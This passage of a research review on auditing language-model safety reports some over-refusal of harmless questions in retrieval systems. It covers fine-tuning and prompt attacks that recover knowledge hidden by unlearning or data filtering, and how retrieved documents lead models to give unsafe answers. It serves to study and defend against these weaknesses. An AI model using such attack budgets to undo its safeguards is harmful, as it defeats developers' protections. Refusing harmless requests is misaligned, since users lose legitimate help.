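S=\frac{(0.70-0.26)-(0.6525-0.6425)}{0.70-0.25}=\frac{0.43}{0.45}\approx 0.96
$$

The table gives the best-scoring version from each method, with its WMDP-Bio accuracy before and after attack.

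| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| PullBack & proJect | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Representation noising (RepNoise) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
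| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Unlearning by representation rerouting lowered the model's accuracy by 44 points, to 0.26. The best prompt attack recovered 2 of those points, and the best tampering attack recovered 40. Someone who tested only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The unlearning score doesn't reflect this recovery either, because it uses accuracy before any attack. Using the accuracy after the tampering attack, 0.66, would lower the score from 0.96 to about 0.07.

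TAR was the most resistant defence, but it lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 7.8 out of 10 to 1.2, and the model's writing was often not fluent.

Recovery was fast. Every fine-tuning attack used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and a single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The attacks trained on biology papers, so they may have retaught some of the knowledge, but 64 extracts from papers could hardly contain the answers to a quarter of WMDP-Bio's more than one thousand questions.

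WMDP-Bio is an imperfect test of hazardous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on it. Their own models, trained without most of the relevant material, still scored about 40% on the full test. A model with no hazardous knowledge can therefore score well above the 25% expected from guessing, and fine-tuning may restore some test-taking skill along with the biology. Test-taking skill can't explain a rise to 0.66. However, the score of 0.26 after unlearning looks odd, because a model that merely lacked the knowledge would probably use such shortcuts and score higher. A score so close to guessing suggests that unlearning disrupted how the model handles biology questions but left much of the knowledge in place.

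Che and colleagues also looked for patterns across the attacks. They made a table of accuracy gains, with a row for each model and a column for each attack, then used principal component analysis, which looks for a few patterns that reproduce most of a table. Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation. If that holds generally, an auditor could learn most of what the eleven attacks reveal by running a few well-chosen ones.

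This finding may not hold generally, because 64 of the 65 models are successive stages of eight training runs and so resemble one another far more than separately developed models would. The largest pattern also separated the two attacks that fine-tune on biology papers from all the others, so an auditor who left those two out to save money would lose the most informative part of the test.

The researchers also claim that tampering gives a cautious estimate of what unseen prompt attacks could achieve, because fine-tuning nearly always did at least as well as prompting. But the estimate can be far too high. For representation rerouting, fine-tuning reached 0.66 and prompts only 0.28, so a company that keeps its weights private would greatly overstate its exposure to prompt attacks if it relied on the fine-tuning result. Milder tampering, such as deleting weights or fine-tuning on ordinary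 text, tracked the success of prompt attacks more closely. Adding tampering results to a statistical model that predicted the worst prompt attack modestly raised its correlation with the actual result, from 0.77 to 0.83.

### Hardened refusals under a strong and a weak attack

Defences that harden refusals have done little better. Hossain and colleagues applied seven of them to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using the settings each defence's developers recommended. They then attacked the 21 resulting models with the same worst-case search they had used on ordinary releases.

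Four of the defences (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left the average harm score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's, on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy from 38–46% to 7–9%, which is no better than guessing. Those models still averaged at least 0.70 for harm after the attacks. TAR lowered the average harm score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models.

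The version of TAR that its developers published looked somewhat stronger, with a worst-case harm score 0.12 below the undefended model's. But it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that loss came from failing to answer in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers.

Several of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues also used the weakened attack that they had run on undefended models, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. They tuned the settings of Booster and a second implementation of TAR to resist that attack. Then they searched again for the best attack on the tuned models, which is a fairer test than reusing the attack used for tuning. The table shows the improvements they highlight.

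| Model and defence | Weakened attack, undefended | Weakened attack, tuned defence | Full-strength attack, tuned defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with Booster | 0.56 | 0.07 | at least 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B with Booster | 0.56 | 0.41 | at least 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR | 0.39 | 0.22 | at least 0.82 |

Booster almost completely protects Qwen3-8B against the weakened attack but hardly protects it against the strong one. Whether the model is tamper-resistant therefore depends on the attack budget, and the term has no definite meaning without a stated budget.

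A durability claim is really a claim about the smallest budget that breaks a model. With *W*<sub>B</sub>(*M*) as the highest harm an attacker can reach within budget *B*, and τ as the level of harm that counts as failure, that budget is

$$
B^{*}_{\tau}(M)=\min\{\,B : W_B(M)\ \ge\ \tau\,\}
$$

An attack that succeeds in 300 steps proves that the defence can be broken in 300 steps or fewer, but a failed attack doesn't prove that other attacks would fail. So that others can check a claim that a defence holds, the developer should report the number of steps in the attack, the number of examples per step, the data and methods used, the number of settings tried, and how much general ability the model had to keep.

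The weakened attack may be a realistic test for a model offered through a fine-tuning service, which can limit training steps and screen data, but not for a model whose weights anyone can download.

### Why thousands of steps became hundreds

Papers that introduce defences often report that the defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues found that when outside researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

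Part of the gap may come from the units. A training step usually processes a batch of examples, so 10,000 examples in batches of 64 make only about 156 steps. Hossain and colleagues restate the developers' figures as thousands of steps, which may exaggerate the disagreement.

O'Brien and colleagues surveyed ten earlier papers and found that the longest attack in each ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps. Łucki and colleagues ran the 3,000-step attack with one example per step. Tamirisa and colleagues ran at most 500 steps, but they used up to 128 examples per step, so they could get through 3,000 examples in 24 steps. Which paper tested hardest therefore depends on whether attacks are measured in steps or in examples.

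A defence can block the attacks its developers tried and still fail against others. RepNoise scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful text to slow later training. But when Deeb and Roger searched a wide range of learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy from a RepNoise model as from the undefended one.

TAR shows that even careful developers can leave gaps. Its training procedure repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack and adjusts the weights so that the attack fails. In an early version, Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making the simulated attacker's errors as large as possible. The attacker did very badly for the first few steps and then recovered, so a short test would have made the defence look strong. They changed the objective and tested the method against as many as 26 attacks with different learning rates, batch sizes and data, including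 some added because they had broken earlier versions of the defence. They claimed resistance to hundreds of steps, a modest claim by the field's standards. Even so, Deeb and Roger point out that the TAR paper reports a weakness to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA.

Durability figures also don't show damage to the model. According to Casper and colleagues, defences that withstand several rounds of fine-tuning tend to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency. Che and colleagues saw this in TAR, where only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised accuracy by more than 10 points, but the model had become nearly useless for conversation.

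### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

If unlearning mostly hides knowledge, a developer can instead try to keep it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues, at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The models differed only in their training data, so the one trained on unfiltered data served as a direct comparison.

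The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms drawn from papers on hazardous biology. These documents made up about 8% of the pre-training data. In the stricter version, the researchers removed all of them. In the looser version, they used a trained classifier during the last stage of training to put back documents that seemed harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

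Filtering had no visible effect on general knowledge. On the WMDP-Bio questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone, accuracy fell from 43% to about 34%, still somewhat above chance. It fell to chance when the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers about hazardous biology for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted relearning substantially throughout the training, and the researchers estimate that they resisted for more than ten times as long as models with existing post-training defences. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking (also called representation rerouting) in a model that had learned the hazardous material. These results would be expected if filtering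 keeps knowledge out of a model while circuit breaking only suppresses it.

Filtering did not stop a model from using information in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking interfered with the models' use of the abstracts, so the two defences complement each other. But when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts, every combination of defences failed.

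How much this matters in practice is uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model. But Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search more effectively than novices, though they know of no direct test of whether large models that know the field search better than those that don't.

Filtering training data also seems to work better for keeping out facts than for preventing behaviour. The researchers tested another group's small model, which had been trained on data that excluded toxic and harmful text. Compared with an unfiltered model, it was only slightly harder to fine-tune to comply with harmful requests, and it was easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. They argue that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a model can pick up a willingness to comply from almost any text.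 The quality of the filter also matters, since OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss appeared to make little difference.

### What the resistance costs to overcome

O'Brien and colleagues concede that the computing power for 10,000 steps is not a major obstacle. They think good training data would be harder to get, and they cite the $200,000 that WMDP's datasets and tests cost. Truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble.

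Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing for someone who already had suitable data. The estimate assumes that the 10,000-step run is enough to restore the lost knowledge, whereas O'Brien and colleagues described their models as still resistant.

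Their own experiments used models that learn from protein sequences. They trained versions of ESM-2, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on data that excluded all viral proteins. These filtered models were worse at predicting viral sequences than unfiltered ones, and the gap grew with model size. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences closed the gap. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. The smaller models cost less.

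The sequences came from a standard protein database, so collecting data was hardly the obstacle that O'Brien and colleagues were counting on. For biological models of this kind, filtering delays only attackers who can't get the sequences. How long filtering holds up in a chatbot may likewise depend more on whether someone publishes a good training set than on anything in the weights.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make filtering stronger. They removed medical documents from the training data, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. After every 50 steps of ordinary pre-training, they also ran one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, to make the model worse at medicine as it learned everything else. They then counted how many tokens of medical text an attacker needed to make each model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

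At about 1 billion parameters, the filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens and the actively suppressed model needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. The advantage of active suppression over filtering alone grew with model size, from about 3 times in the smallest model (113 million parameters). Adding RMU to the filtered model after training raised the number of tokens needed only to 0.15 million. General ability suffered little.

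The amount of training is small despite the large multiple, since a single data-centre chip could train a model of this size on 2 million tokens in about a minute. The attacker's target was also fairly easy to reach, because a model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by learning how they are written. On medical exam questions, the suppressed model stayed behind the filtered one even after much longer training.

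Filtering alone withstood up to 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment and 0.10 million in this one, a difference of about 3,000 times. The models differed in size, subject and training. The researchers also used different criteria for a successful attack, with one experiment requiring correct answers to difficult questions and the other requiring fluent prediction of medical text. A token budget is hard to interpret unless the developer also states what the attacker had to achieve.

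## Comparing the same model with and without retrieved documents

Retrieved documents can supply knowledge that a model lacks, as in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment with filtered models. They can also change the behaviour of a model that has the knowledge but normally refuses to provide it. An auditor measures this second effect by comparing the same model's answers with and without retrieved documents.

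### From question to answer

A retrieval system combines a retriever *R* with a language model *G*. When a user asks a question *q*, the retriever scores every document in the corpus for relevance and returns the *k* documents with the highest scores, *D*<sub>k</sub> = {*d*<sub>1</sub>, …, *d*<sub>k</sub>}. Software joins them to the question and an instruction *i*, such as an order to answer only from the documents. The model then writes its response *r*. An and colleagues write this as

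$$
r = G(i \oplus D_k \oplus q)
$$

where ⊕ stands for the template that arranges the parts into a single input. Without retrieval, the response is

$$
r = G(i' \oplus q)
$$

where *i′* is an instruction that doesn't mention documents.

The ranking determines what the model reads. An and colleagues used BM25, a long-established method that scores a document *d* by the words it shares with the question:

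$$
\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\ell}\right)}
$$

Here *f*(*t*, *d*) is the number of times the word *t* appears in document *d*, and IDF(*t*) is a weight that is larger for rarer words. The length of the document is |*d*|, and ℓ is the average document length in the corpus. The constants *k*<sub>1</sub> and *b* control how much repetition and document length affect the score.

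BM25 compares words and ignores meaning, so it can return odd results. For a test question about how to escape the police in a high-speed chase, the top five passages included one on how Spitfire pilots could get away from faster German fighters. Many systems instead use a dense retriever, which turns the question and each document into a list of numbers and returns the documents whose lists are closest to the question's. A retriever that finds more relevant passages might produce different safety results, but An and colleagues did not test one.

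The auditor tries to hold everything constant except the documents. In this study, the two conditions compared as follows:

| Part | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Question | the harmful question | the same question |
| Model | the released weights | the same weights |
| Documents | none | the five top-ranked passages |
| Instruction | use only your own knowledge | use only the documents |
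| Judge model | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 2 |

The instruction has to change too, because a model can't be told to use documents when there are none. An and colleagues kept the wording as similar as they could and added a third condition, in which the model could use both the documents and its own knowledge. Unsafe answers were about as common there as when the model was told to use only the documents, so forbidding outside knowledge doesn't seem to explain the results.

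### Eleven models and 5,592 harmful questions

The corpus was a June 2024 copy of the English Wikipedia with personal information removed. The researchers split it into about 20.5 million passages of at least 1,000 characters. Their 5,592 questions came from nine public datasets and covered 16 categories of risk, from malware to unlicensed legal advice. They assumed that the user asks the question directly, without tricks in the wording, and that nobody has planted documents in the corpus.

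The table shows the share of answers that the judge labelled unsafe. The last two columns split the questions by whether any of the five retrieved passages contained a harmful answer. The second column is calculated from those two.

| Model | No documents | With documents | Safe documents | Harmful documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 8.8% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 9.2% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
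| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 8.4% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 13.7% | 11.7% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 12.8% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 8.7% | 22.0% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 37.1% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5% | 38.8% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

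Eight of the eleven models became markedly less safe when given retrieved documents. Zephyr, fine-tuned from Mistral without keeping its safety training, was already so unsafe that the documents made little difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained the safest, although its low rate of unsafe responses roughly tripled. Gemma seemed unaffected, but for a reason that has little to do with safety.

An and colleagues conclude that the safest model without retrieval will probably be the safest with it. The two rankings are similar across all eleven models, but ordinary safety tests, run without documents, would not have helped a buyer choose among the models that looked safest. Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all gave unsafe responses 0.3% of the time without documents, but 8.8%, 9.2% and 1.0% of the time with them.

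The rise from 0.3% to 9.2% over 5,592 questions is too large to be due to chance, since the standard error of the second figure is only about 0.4 points. Errors by the judge are a more serious concern. Llama Guard 2 and a second judge model disagreed 15% of the time, which is more than the entire 9.2%. Without documents, most of Llama-3-8B's answers were short refusals, which are easy to grade. With documents, the judge had to grade long passages about crime or weapons and may have made more mistakes. An auditor can check for this by having people grade a sample of answers from each condition.

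### How the risk profile changes

Without documents, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers in 7 of the 16 categories. It did worst on unlicensed legal advice, malware and personalised financial advice. With documents, it gave unsafe answers in all 16, and the rate rose in every one. There was a clear risk in misinformation, adult content and political campaigning, where the model had been safe without documents.

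The jump from 7 categories to 16 partly reflects the larger number of unsafe answers. A rate of 0.3% is about 17 answers out of 5,592. If 17 answers were spread at random across 16 equally risky categories, about five categories would have none. The sizes of the increases are therefore more informative than the number of affected categories.

The pattern of increases across categories also differed between models, even though every model read the same passages for the same questions. If the documents alone caused the change, the models should have become unsafe in much the same categories. An auditor therefore can't use one model's risk profile to predict another's, or assume that a category is safe because the corpus contains little harmful material about it.

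Category results also depend on the judge. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) had three judge models grade the same answers to harmful questions. The overall shares labelled unsafe were fairly close, at 14%, 17% and 20%. But on questions about cyberattacks, Llama Guard 3 labelled 24% of answers unsafe and ShieldGemma only 4%. On chemical weapons, ShieldGemma was stricter, at 33% against 16%. An auditor who switched from Llama Guard 3 to ShieldGemma could conclude that a system's main weakness had changed from cyberattacks to chemical weapons, even though its answers were the same.

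Some categories also need a different definition when a system is built for a specific purpose. For example, An and colleagues point out that answering legal questions from a corpus of statutes may not count as practising law without a licence. Likewise, a hospital that connects a model to its clinical guidelines wants medical answers, many of which a standard test would mark as violations.

### Most unsafe answers followed safe documents

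An and colleagues tested whether harmful passages in Wikipedia caused the problem, in which case a cleaner corpus could fix it. They had two judge models check the retrieved passages, and labelled a set of five as harmful if both judges agreed that at least one passage contained an unsafe answer to the question. They then read the flagged passages and corrected false alarms. Only 5.3% of the sets were harmful, mostly ones about malware, where the history of a famous virus can also answer the question.

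For Llama-3-8B, the overall rate of unsafe answers combines the rates for the two kinds of document set:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(\text{unsafe answer}) &= P(\text{safe docs})\,P(\text{unsafe answer}\mid\text{safe docs})\\
&\quad + P(\text{harmful docs})\,P(\text{unsafe answer}\mid\text{harmful docs})\\
&= 0.947\times0.079+0.053\times0.315\\
&\approx 0.075+0.017=0.092
\end{aligned}
$$

The share of unsafe answers that followed safe documents is then

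$$
P(\text{safe docs}\mid\text{unsafe answer})=\frac{0.947\times0.079}{0.947\times0.079+0.053\times0.315}\approx0.82
$$

The retrieved set of documents was safe for about 5,296 questions and harmful for about 296. The model gave roughly 418 unsafe answers in the first group and 93 in the second, so about 82% of its unsafe answers were to questions with safe documents.

Retrieving harmful documents made an unsafe answer about four times as likely, but these documents accounted for less than a fifth of unsafe answers because the system retrieved none for most questions. If an operator removed every harmful passage and the model then gave unsafe answers to the affected questions at the same rate as to the rest, the overall unsafe rate would fall from 9.2% to 7.9%, still far above the 0.3% without documents.

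Mislabelled documents are unlikely to change this conclusion. The procedure probably missed some harmful passages, because both judges had to agree before anyone looked at a passage. But to explain all 418 unsafe answers, the researchers would have had to overlook about 1,300 harmful sets, a quarter of those they called safe. This estimate assumes that the model responded to the overlooked sets as it did to the harmful sets they caught.

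The calculation shows that safe documents do not guarantee safe answers, but it doesn't show what causes the unsafe ones. Adding documents lengthened the input, introduced text on the same subject as the request, and changed the task. Any of these changes could have weakened the model's refusals. Separating their effects requires controlled tests that change one element at a time.

Some of the gap between 7.9% and 31.5% may come from the subject of the questions rather than the harmful text. Questions that retrieved harmful passages were mostly about malware, one of the subjects on which Llama-3-8B was already weakest. Measuring the effect of the harmful text alone would require giving the model safe and harmful passages for the same question.

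### How harmless passages lead to harmful answers

An and colleagues read a sample of unsafe answers that the model gave when supplied with safe documents, and found two ways this happened. In the first, the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose. When they asked for a political speech that would mislead the public about climate change, the retrieved passages included discussions of why people deny climate change and how to change their minds. Llama-3-8B seems to have reused the reasons for denial as arguments in the speech.

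In the second route, the model used information from its training, despite the instruction to use only the documents. Llama-3-8B refused the request about escaping the police when it had no documents, but wrote a guide when given the five Wikipedia passages. Most of the advice was in none of the passages, so they seem to have led the model to give information it had already learned.

The guide also shows that the rate of unsafe answers doesn't measure how helpful those answers are. Its one borrowed point was to use GPS trackers, which police attach to fleeing cars, and elsewhere it advised the driver to surrender. Llama Guard 2 only labels answers safe or unsafe, so an incompetent unsafe answer counts as much as an expert one. The StrongREJECT score also rates how specific and convincing an answer is, so it would better indicate how much help the user received.

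A general tendency to ignore the instruction to use only the documents doesn't explain the second route. An and colleagues asked each model harmless factual questions with five random, irrelevant passages. A model that used only those passages should have got none right. Llama-3-8B got 0.3% right, compared with 65.2% when it had relevant passages, so it almost never fell back on its own knowledge. Phi-3-Medium got 28.8% right with the random passages. Llama-3-8B did, however, go beyond relevant passages to answer a harmful request.

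The researchers suspect that safety training carries over poorly to summarising sources because it mostly consists of requests without documents. The model may treat a subject that appears in its sources as acceptable to discuss. They did not test this explanation. They also did not count how many answers arose by each route, so it is unclear whether filtering the documents or retraining the model would prevent more of them.

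Supplying less text does not solve the problem, because a single document was enough to change the models' behaviour noticeably. More documents tended to produce more unsafe answers, although nearly all of the documents were safe. The number of documents retrieved, *k*, is therefore part of the system an auditor tests, and a result for *k* = 1 may be too optimistic for a product that retrieves ten. A larger *k* both lengthens the input and makes it more likely to include something relevant, so this result can't separate the effects of length and content.

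### When refusal means the model could not answer

Gemma-7B's unsafe rate fell slightly when it had documents, from 3.4% to about 2.9%, but this may partly reflect difficulty using them. To test whether the models could use documents, An and colleagues asked them 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved passages. Gemma answered only 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%, often saying that the passages contained nothing relevant. The other ten models answered between 63.6% and 77.8% correctly, and none refused more than 4.7%.

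Gemma therefore looked safe partly because it was bad at reading the passages. It refused too rarely on the harmless test for this to explain the whole result, but the passages in that test always contained the answer. Most of the harmful questions came with passages that did not, and Gemma probably gave up more often on those. Poor reading doesn't explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet's low unsafe rate, because that model had the highest reading score, 77.8%.

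A reading test serves the same purpose here as the ability limit in a fine-tuning audit. Without a reading test, an auditor could recommend a model that would become dangerous as soon as the developer improved how well it reads.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser sorted refusals by their stated reason. Models gave unsafe answers least often when the passages they received were irrelevant, partly because they refused for lack of information. In one case, Phi-4 had refused a request about a violent method as harmful, but when given passages about gardening, it replied that they did not cover the subject. Both replies are safe, but the second may depend on what the corpus contains, and a better search or a new document could remove that refusal.

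Retrieval can also make a model refuse too much. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, paired harmless questions with sets of three, five or seven passages, most of which included harmful text. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, while Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. For the related model Llama-3-8B, refusals stayed low when all the passages were harmless and rose steeply as the number of harmful ones increased. These sets contained far more harmful text than Wikipedia supplied in An and colleagues' study, so the 53.4% does not predict the refusal rate in ordinary use. But an audit still needs to include harmless questions, because a firm might otherwise mistake a system that refuses its customers' harmless questions for a safe one.

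### Newer models and live search

All eleven models in the main study came out in 2023 or 2024, and their exact rates are now mostly of historical interest. Later tests have used newer models, live web search and agents, which can choose their own searches.

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested five small or inexpensive models without retrieval, with retrieval from Wikipedia, and with retrieval from the open web. On both tests of harmful requests, every model refused less often with retrieval unless the researchers added safety instructions. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell from 96% to between 85% and 89% on one test, and from 75% to between 57% and 68% on the other. In these figures, the open web was not consistently worse than Wikipedia, although the paper describes safety as getting worse with broader access.

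*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) also found that search agents gave more harmful answers than the models they were built on. Fine-tuning the agents only to answer ordinary questions correctly made them more harmful still. The harmful effects of fine-tuning and retrieval can therefore combine, so a firm that does both needs to test the finished system.

The effect was still large in tests published in May 2026. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, had eight open models fetch a web page related to a harmful request, and the share of answers that scored at least 3 out of 5 for harm rose from 28.7% to 47.1%. They also tested six commercial models with pages that argued against the harmful behaviour. Harm scores rose in all six, but by less than 0.1 points in GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model. The scores of the two Gemini models rose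 by 0.39 and 0.61 points.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser's results from September 2026 are more mixed. All of the five open models they tested gave more unsafe answers when a passage contained the answer to the harmful question. When the passages were on the subject but lacked the answer, three of the five gave unsafe answers at roughly the same rate as without documents, or a lower one. Safe documents may therefore be less of a problem for some newer models than they were for Llama-3-8B. The models' safety ranking also changed. Qwen-2.5-7B was third safest without documents but least safe with passages that contained the answer.

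*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains the newest comparison, in which the developer Reflection tested its open-weight model Beam with and without web search. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests without search and a slightly smaller share with it. The change appears smaller than the one in Llama-3-8B, but the two studies measured different things. Reflection counted any attempt to answer a harmful request as a failure, even if the model withheld the dangerous details. Its test therefore can't detect whether search makes harmful answers more detailed, so harm could increase even if the refusal rate stayed the same.

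These studies suggest that retrieval still weakens refusals in many models, by amounts ranging from slight to severe. There is least evidence about the strongest closed models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service.

### Why old prompt tests transfer badly

An and colleagues tested whether a developer can reuse the results of attacking its model with hostile prompts when the model becomes part of a retrieval system. They used GCG and AutoDAN, two programs that use a model's internal calculations to search for text that, when added to a request, makes the model comply. GCG produces unreadable text, while AutoDAN's text resembles ordinary language. They chose 50 harmful questions that the model refused both with and without documents, and ran each program five times per question.

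Both programs often succeeded against Llama-3-8B without documents. When the researchers sent the same prompts to the model with retrieved documents, most failed, regardless of the number of documents. AutoDAN's prompts transferred slightly better than the other program's. The gap was smaller for Mistral-7B v0.3, which was less safe to begin with.

The prompts fail partly because the programs fit them closely to one input, and documents change that input. There is a second complication. If *s* is the added text, the retriever receives *q* and *s* together and may return different documents:

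$$
R(q\oplus s)\neq R(q)
$$

An and colleagues saw this when they ran the search on the retrieval system itself. They fixed the five documents retrieved for the original question and searched for added text that worked with them, and again often succeeded. When they submitted the finished prompts to the full system, it retrieved different documents and the success rate dropped. The rate was still higher than for prompts developed without documents, and it was highest when the number of documents matched the number used in the search.

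Results from testing a model without documents can therefore overstate or understate its safety with retrieval. Llama-3-8B almost always refused plain harmful questions without documents, which made the retrieval system look much safer than it was. The optimised prompts made the system look less safe than it was, because they jailbroke the model alone but mostly failed against the system. An auditor can't correct for this by adding a margin to the old score, because the size and direction of the error depend on the kind of prompt.

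The study covers only two models, 50 questions and two related programs, so prompts written by people might transfer better. It also leaves the worst case for retrieval systems unknown. Retrieving documents again after every change to the prompt would make the test more realistic, but An and colleagues warn that this is slow and may never find a working prompt. They suggest looking instead for prompts that work with many sets of documents. Until someone develops such a method, a retrieval system that resists these programs provides only weak evidence that it would resist an attack designed for it.

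## Which part of retrieval weakens safety

Harmful documents cannot explain most of the damage in the comparison of eleven models, because 94.7% of the document sets were safe. The other possible causes are a relevant topic, a longer input and, in products where the model does its own searching or browsing, the act of fetching. An auditor can test each cause with a different comparison:

| Possible cause | Comparison |
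|---|---|
| Harmful facts in the documents | documents that contain the answer, against documents on the same subject that do not |
| A relevant topic | documents on the same subject without the answer, against unrelated documents |
| Longer input | unrelated documents, against no documents |
| The act of fetching | a page the model fetches, against the same text pasted into its input |

The remedy depends on the cause. If harmful facts in the corpus weaken safety, a firm can remove them. If the relevance of the retrieved text is the cause, the firm can't remove it, because relevance is the reason for using retrieval. If the act of fetching is to blame, engineers can change when the software does it.

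### Documents with and without the answer

RAG-Safety-Bench, which Indira Saravanan and Fraser published in September 2026, covers every comparison in the table except the one about fetching. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write harmful questions that particular Wikipedia articles could answer. The full set has 987 questions, but 304 concern explosives, so they used a balanced set of 346 across 20 kinds of harm. Five open models answered each question in four conditions: with no documents, with the article containing the answer, with articles on the same subject that lacked it, and with random harmless articles. The researchers gave the articles to the models directly, so no model could look safe just because a search engine had missed the dangerous article.

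Claude Opus 4.7 then compared each response with a summary of the harmful answer. It marked a response accurate if the response conveyed at least one of the specific facts or methods in the summary. The table shows the share of accurate responses.

| Model | No documents | Answer present | Same subject, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
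| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Having the answer in the input raised accuracy by 31 to 67 points. Articles on the same subject raised Qwen's accuracy by only 1.4 points, or about five questions, and three of the other models became less accurate with them.

Accuracy does not measure harm, however, because a response that describes some other dangerous method counts as inaccurate, while one that recounts a historical crime may be accurate and harmless. Indira Saravanan and Fraser therefore measured harm separately, counting a response as unsafe if at least two of three judge models flagged it. The judges flagged fewer responses than Claude marked accurate. When the researchers read some of the accurate responses that were not flagged, they found descriptions of past events and nonviolent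 crimes that the judges probably should have flagged. Other responses explained harmful techniques with a disclaimer that the information was for educational purposes only.

The distinction matters most for Qwen. Articles on the same subject as the question barely changed its accuracy but raised its rate of unsafe responses well above the rate without documents, so an auditor who measured only accuracy would have missed the change in safety. In one case, Qwen refused a question about a chemical agent when it had no documents. Given articles on the subject, it responded that they lacked the information, then answered from what it had learned in training. Given random articles, it also responded that they lacked the information, but it did not answer the question.

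Of the other four models, only Phi gave unsafe responses more often with same-subject articles than without documents, and its rate was very low throughout. A relevant topic alone therefore clearly affected only one model, whereas harmful facts made all five less safe.

Small differences between the conditions are hard to interpret because the conditions varied in more than content. Models received one article in the answer condition but usually three in the other two. In 42% of cases, the article in the answer condition contained only part of the answer, so a fuller document might have weakened safety more. The researchers also changed the instructions, telling models to use only their own knowledge when they had no documents and only the documents when they had them. Some of Gemma's drop from 25.7% to 8.7% may have occurred simply because it followed the second instruction.

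### Longer input

Random articles produced the safest responses in all five models, which Indira Saravanan and Fraser take as evidence that longer input alone does not weaken safety. This is a weak test because the models were told to use only the documents, and a model given unrelated articles has an obvious reason not to answer. The random articles could also be very short. In the example they print, the three random articles total about 8,300 characters, and one has only 32. The three articles on the same subject total about 33,900.

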